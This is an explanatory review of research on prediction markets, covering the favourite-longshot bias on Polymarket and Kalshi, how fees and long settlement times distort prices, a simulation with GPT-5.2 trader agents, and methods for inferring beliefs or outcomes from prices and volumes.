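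The main weakness of these records for inferring beliefs is that they don't show everything a trader holds. An observer needs to know this to interpret a risk-averse trader's latest trade. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) examines a selection of Polymarket accounts and finds that transfers in and out and contract redemptions make up 27.4% of recorded actions. An observer who added up only purchases and sales would miss these.

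Trades in related contracts can also mislead. Polymarket ran separate markets on a Trump victory and a Harris victory in 2024. Someone who bought 100 "yes" shares in each would hold a nearly riskless bundle worth about $100, even though they would seem optimistic about both candidates. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) groups markets by event before it links them to accounts. Its records include 1.14 billion trades worth about $41 billion, from November 2022 to August 2026.

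One person may have several accounts, or "wallets", and several people may share one, as Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) point out in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*. They exclude purchases by wallets that trade mostly with a few others, because some of the owners may be trading with themselves to make a market look busy, and such trades reveal nothing about beliefs. The excluded wallets are 17.7% of the total but account for only 3.9% of the money spent.

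Some wallets repeatedly buy contracts in the same price range. Each month, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe identify the 10% of wallets that had spent the largest shares of their money on contracts below 10 cents over the previous six months, after adjusting for how much and in which categories they traded. In the following month, these wallets accounted for 26.6% of the money spent on such contracts. Six months later, 30.4% of those that could still be classified were again in the top 10%, three times the share expected by chance.

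These buyers lost 22.0% on their cheap contracts, compared with 20.3% for everyone else, so they were not much worse at choosing them. Their habit suggests that a purchase at 3 cents may partly reflect a general liking for 3-cent contracts. The habit could equally come from repeatedly overestimating small probabilities, or from a strategy of buying cheaply and reselling.

### How often cheap contracts pay off

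If the price of a contract equals the probability of the event, contracts that cost 5 cents should pay off about 5% of the time. Checking this requires no information about individual traders, but it does require many contracts, because one surprising result is weak evidence that the price was wrong.

Prediction markets generally compare well with other forecasts. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) cites a comparison of the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The market was closer than the poll to the final result 74% of the time, and its average error on election eve was 1.33 percentage points.

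Smaller errors can still follow a pattern, such as the favourite-longshot bias that Bürgi and colleagues document on Kalshi. They also model how the bias differs between people who post offers and people who accept them. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe measure the bias on Polymarket using 561 million purchases, worth $22.5 billion, in markets that settled by March 2026. They calculate the return on each purchase if held until the market settled, ignoring fees. They call contracts below 10 cents longshots and those at 90 cents or more favourites.

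| How the average is taken | Return on longshots | Return on favourites |
|---|---|---|
| Every market counts equally | −6.30% | +0.28% |
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.35% | +0.83% |
| Every event counts equally | +4.09% | +0.39% |

In the first two rows, longshots lose money and favourites earn a little, as the favourite-longshot bias implies. In the third, longshots make money. The first and third rows differ because one event can include many markets. A tournament may have a separate market for each team, and one event in the data has 144 markets. Counting every market equally gives more weight to events with many markets, which tended to have worse longshot returns.

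The loss per dollar is larger because people spent most on longshots in events where longshots did badly. This estimate is uncertain despite the large number of purchases, because it depends heavily on the outcomes of large events. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 47.0% to a gain of 8.3%.

A large percentage loss can correspond to a very small error in the probability. The 19.35% loss amounts to 0.23 cents per contract, which implies an average price of about 1.2 cents for contracts that pay off slightly less than 1% of the time. On average, the price therefore overstates the probability by only 0.23 percentage points, even though people who regularly buy such contracts would lose about a fifth of the money they spend on them.

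The average return and the average pricing error can have opposite signs. Suppose one contract costs 1 cent and has a 0.5% chance of paying, and another costs 8 cents and has a 9% chance. The expected returns are −50% and +12.5%, an average loss of 18.75%. But the first price is half a percentage point too high and the second is one point too low, so on average prices are a quarter of a point too low. Similarly, when every market in the Polymarket data counts equally, longshots lose 6.30% on average but pay off 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices imply.

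The bias also varies between subjects, as the next table shows.

| Category | Longshots, markets equal | Longshots, dollars equal | Favourites, markets equal | Favourites, dollars equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | −16.3% | −46.2% | +1.04% | +1.42% |
| Crypto | −14.8% | −12.6% | +0.64% | +0.54% |
| Culture | −26.5% | −18.8% | +0.74% | +0.83% |
| Technology | −20.7% | −18.9% | +0.82% | +0.85% |
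| Finance | −2.6% | −72.4% | +0.09% | +1.83% |
| Weather | −25.2% | +24.7% | +0.50% | +0.03% |
| Sports | +2.4% | +18.1% | −0.23% | +0.14% |

The bias is clearest in politics and cryptocurrency, where all four estimates in each category differ significantly from zero. Sports markets show no sign of it, although researchers first found it in racetrack betting. An observer therefore can't correct every price by the same formula, because a correction that suited political contracts would make sports forecasts worse.

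### One price error, several causes

Even a reliable pattern of errors does not show what traders believed. If contracts priced at 5 cents pay off only 4% of the time, for example, each explanation in the table would produce that same error.

| Possible cause | What would lead to a price of 5 cents | What traders believe |
|---|---|---|
| Taste for risk | All traders value wealth w by w^1.08 | 0.04 |
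| Limited budgets | Risk-neutral traders stake all they have, and their beliefs are spread evenly from 0.029 to 0.051 | 0.04 on average |
| Mistaken beliefs | All traders overestimate the probability | 0.05 |
| Fees | Some people buy for fun, and betting against them costs one cent per contract | 0.04, apart from the people buying for fun |
| Tied-up money | Some people buy for fun, and the others could earn 4% a year elsewhere while they wait more than 97 days for settlement | 0.04, apart from the people buying for fun |

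The price matches what traders believe only in the third case. In the first two, a very slight taste for risk or a disagreement of about two percentage points is enough to make the price differ from those beliefs. Fees and tied-up money prevent people who notice this error from profiting by correcting it, but they don't create it.

High fees can let much larger pricing errors persist. At the time of the 2016 primaries, PredictIt took 10% of the profit on each winning trade and 5% of withdrawals. Suppose a candidate has a 5% chance of winning, and a trader deposits money for one bet and withdraws any proceeds. Betting against the candidate has an expected profit only if the "yes" contract costs more than 10.7 cents. Betting on the candidate requires a price below 4.3 cents. Any price between these two could persist even if every trader believed the chance was 5%, and most of that range is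 above 5 cents.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe check whether longshot losses occur only under the conditions that particular explanations require. Longshots also lose money in markets with no reported fee. When every market counts equally, they lose 5.2% in those markets and 13.0% in markets with a reported fee. But when every dollar counts equally, they lose 20.8% without a fee and gain 10.0% with one.

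Inexperience doesn't explain the losses either. They appear at every level of experience, and the quarter of cases with the most earlier trading had the largest loss, 28.7% per dollar.

The test most relevant to budgets uses a rule about collateral, the money a trader must put up to create contracts for sale. In a race with three candidates, creating a "yes" and a "no" contract for each one normally takes $3. In some events, Polymarket lets traders share collateral between rival outcomes, so $1 creates one "yes" contract on every candidate. If a shortage of cash keeps people from selling overpriced longshots, losses should be smaller in these events. They were larger, at 7.8% compared with 5.9% when every market is weighted equally, and 25.8% compared with 9.8% when every dollar is weighted equally.

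This result counts against a simple version of the budget explanation but doesn't rule it out. It compares different events, and those with shared collateral have several rival outcomes. Events with many markets tend to have poor longshot returns anyway, so shared collateral could reduce losses in these events and still leave them at least as large as in other events.

Longshot buyers' losses also depended on how they bought. When every market counts equally, those who accepted a seller's price lost 31.2%, while those who posted an offer and waited lost 3.5%. Part of a longshot buyer's loss may therefore come from paying extra to trade immediately, since one extra cent on a contract worth 3 cents is a third of its value.

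Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also followed a set of longshot purchases by people who had posted offers. Later trades took place at prices higher than the buyers had paid, by 4.9% after five minutes, 7.0% after an hour and 6.6% after a day. At settlement, the same purchases had lost 36.3%. The later trades may have been at sellers' asking prices, so the buyers might not have been able to sell for that much.

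Even so, these figures suggest another reason a purchase may not reveal the payoff a trader expects. Someone who pays 5 cents hoping to resell at 6 tomorrow is forecasting the price, and may think the contract will almost certainly end up worthless. In the simple theory, traders hold their contracts until settlement, so forecasting the price is the same as forecasting the payoff.

### Money tied up in distant contracts

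A long wait for settlement works like a tighter budget, because money in one contract can't go into anything else. In Maresca's example, a contract costs 50 cents and a trader believes it has a 0.60 probability of paying out. The expected profit is 10 cents, or 20%, whether the contract settles tomorrow or in five years. Over five years, 20% is 3.7% a year, and a bond that pays 4% a year would earn more with less risk.

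The effect differs between the two sides of the market. For a contract at 5 cents, a bet on "yes" ties up 5 cents per share, while a bet on "no" ties up 95. The next table shows the range of prices at which risk-neutral traders would not trade if they all believed the probability was 0.05 and could earn 4% a year elsewhere.

| Time until settlement | Worth buying "yes" below | Worth buying "no" above |
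|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 5.0 cents | 5.0 cents |
| 3 months | 5.0 cents | 5.9 cents |
| 1 year | 4.8 cents | 8.7 cents |
| 2 years | 4.6 cents | 12.2 cents |
| 5 years | 4.1 cents | 21.9 cents |

For the two-year contract, buying "no" is worthwhile only if a share costs less than 0.95/1.04² = 87.8 cents, so "yes" must cost more than 12.2 cents. If enthusiasts push the price of "yes" up to 12 cents, traders who know it should be 5 have no reason to correct it, and an observer who took the price as their belief would overestimate it by a factor of more than two. If traders think an event has a 0.50 chance, they have no reason to trade at prices between 46.2 and 53.8 cents, so the price is as likely to be too low as too high. Long waits therefore tend to move extreme prices towards 50 cents.

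The range can be much wider for a trader with little money and many opportunities. Someone who can find a new bet each month with an expected return of 2% would earn about 27% in a year. If this trader thought an event had a 5% chance of happening, they would ignore a one-year contract on it unless its price was above 25 cents.

Page and Clemen's 2013 study of Intrade, which Maresca describes, covered more than 500,000 trades across 1,787 markets. Prices were reasonably accurate close to settlement. In markets with over 100 days left, unlikely events were overpriced and likely ones underpriced, with errors of between 4.7 and 10.9 percentage points at prices of 0.20 and 0.80.

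The two largest platforms now pay interest on open positions, Kalshi since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025. In February 2026, Kalshi paid 3.25% a year and Polymarket paid 4%. Both pay it on a position's current value, so if a trader buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and the price falls to 25, they earn interest on $250 instead of the $500 they spent.

Interest narrows the range of prices at which traders don't trade. At Kalshi's rate, if the price hardly moves, the upper end of the two-year range falls from 12.2 cents to about 6.5 cents. Interest narrows the range less for a trader who could otherwise make a profitable bet elsewhere or invest in the stock market.

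Too few long-running markets have settled since the change to measure its effect directly, so Maresca simulated it. Each market had ten traders, all run by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and told to accept either high or medium risk. The event's true probability was 0.05 or 0.95. Each trader saw the results of 200 random draws with that probability, then traded for ten rounds. Afterwards, the traders could put their remaining money into a safe asset with a 4% annual return or a risky one with an expected return of 10%. Maresca ran 100 markets under each of four conditions.

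| Time until settlement | Interest on positions | Average price error at the end (percentage points) | Gap between final price and traders' average belief (percentage points) | Share of wealth in the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | No | 2.0 | 1.6 | 74.9% |
| 2 years | No | 2.8 | 2.3 | 16.9% |
| 4 days | Yes | 2.0 | 1.5 | 74.4% |
| 2 years | Yes | 2.1 | 1.7 | 61.6% |

The traders stated their beliefs in every round, so the fourth column directly measures how well the price reflected them. Without interest, a two-year wait made the price reflect those beliefs less accurately, because traders kept their money for other investments. Paying interest removed about 83% of the wait's effect on accuracy and more than tripled the share of wealth in the market.

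The wait added only 0.72 percentage points to the average price error, compared with a bias of about six points in the theoretical model Maresca used. Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem, partly because distant events are harder to forecast. But greater uncertainty alone doesn't explain Page and Clemen's result. If a distant event is hard to forecast, its price should be nearer 0.50, and events at that price should still happen as often as the price implies.

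The simulation may also understate the effect. All ten traders had good evidence about the true probability, so there were no enthusiasts to push the price away from it. The calculation above gives the largest error that informed traders would leave uncorrected, and how close a real market's error comes to that limit depends on what its other traders do. Maresca also left out cautious traders because they rarely entered the market in trial runs.

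### Working backwards from prices and volumes

A set of related prices or a long history might reveal more than a single purchase. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) uses Kalshi contracts that pay if monthly American inflation exceeds a given level. Suppose the contract for "above 0.2%" costs 70 cents, "above 0.3%" costs 35 cents and "above 0.4%" costs 10 cents. Subtracting neighbouring prices gives probabilities of 30% for inflation of 0.2% or less, 35% for 0.2 to 0.3%, 25% for 0.3 to 0.4%, and 10% for anything higher.

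Angelini calculates 522 such distributions, from 30 days to one hour before the release of official figures. For the main inflation index, the mean of the distribution had a typical error of 0.17 percentage points, compared with 0.27 for the average of the previous six months. When inflation came in 0.1 percentage points higher than professional forecasters expected, the probability that the next figure would exceed 0.3% rose by about 4.7 percentage points, after allowing for the forecasters' new prediction.

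These distributions describe prices and need not match any trader's beliefs. Suppose half the traders are almost certain that inflation will be 0.2% and the other half that it will be 0.4%. If both halves have equal wealth and log utility, the prices imply an even chance of each, although no trader is that uncertain. Angelini finds that the distributions become wider after large surprises, but we can't tell from prices alone whether individual traders became less sure or disagreed more.

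The bias in cheap contracts also distorts the estimated probability of extreme inflation, because the method takes that probability directly from their prices. If a contract on very high inflation costs 5 cents when the true chance is 4%, the method overstates that chance by a quarter.

In *Prediction Markets as Bayesian Inverse Problems*, Madrigal-Cianci, Monsalve Maya and Breakey (2026) use the whole history of prices and trading volumes to try to infer whether the event will happen, rather than what traders believe. Their model treats each change in the log-odds of the price as coming from one of several hidden types of trader. Informed traders tend to move the price towards the truth, noise traders move it at random, and manipulators move it away from the truth. The mixture of types can vary with trading volume.

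An observer compares how likely the recorded price changes would be if the event is going to happen and if it isn't, then multiplies their starting odds by the ratio of these two likelihoods. For example, suppose changes in log-odds follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, centred on +0.1 if the event will happen and −0.1 if it won't. A rise in price from 0.50 to 0.667 increases the log-odds by 0.693. The ratio is e^(2 × 0.1 × 0.693/0.25) = 1.74, so an observer who started at a probability of 0.50 moves to 0.635.

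If manipulators caused the rise, the two centres swap places, and the same price change implies a probability of 0.365. The prices alone don't show which reading is correct. Madrigal-Cianci and colleagues resolve this by assuming that informed traders push prices towards the truth. They prove that the method fails if every active trader is uninformed, or if manipulators cancel out the informed traders' effect.

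When the two outcomes do lead to different patterns, the observer's chance of error shrinks exponentially as the history grows. In the main simulation, it fell by an estimated 1.5% per period, so reducing it tenfold takes about 150 periods. The method became much less accurate when the basic weight of informed traders fell below about 15%. These tests all used artificial data from the same kind of model the observer assumed, so they don't show how well the method would work on Kalshi or Polymarket.

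The model also takes trading volume as given and assumes that price changes are independent once the outcome, the volumes and the mixture of traders are known. In real markets, people often trade more because they have learned something, and busy periods tend to cluster. Madrigal-Cianci and colleagues suggest that data on orders and traders' identities would help separate informed trading from other trading.

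A history of prices and volumes isn't enough to identify individual traders' beliefs, even in an LMSR, which is much simpler than an exchange, because traders with different beliefs and attitudes to risk can leave identical records. On an exchange, each trade also has a seller, whose reasons for trading are just as hard to identify as the buyer's.
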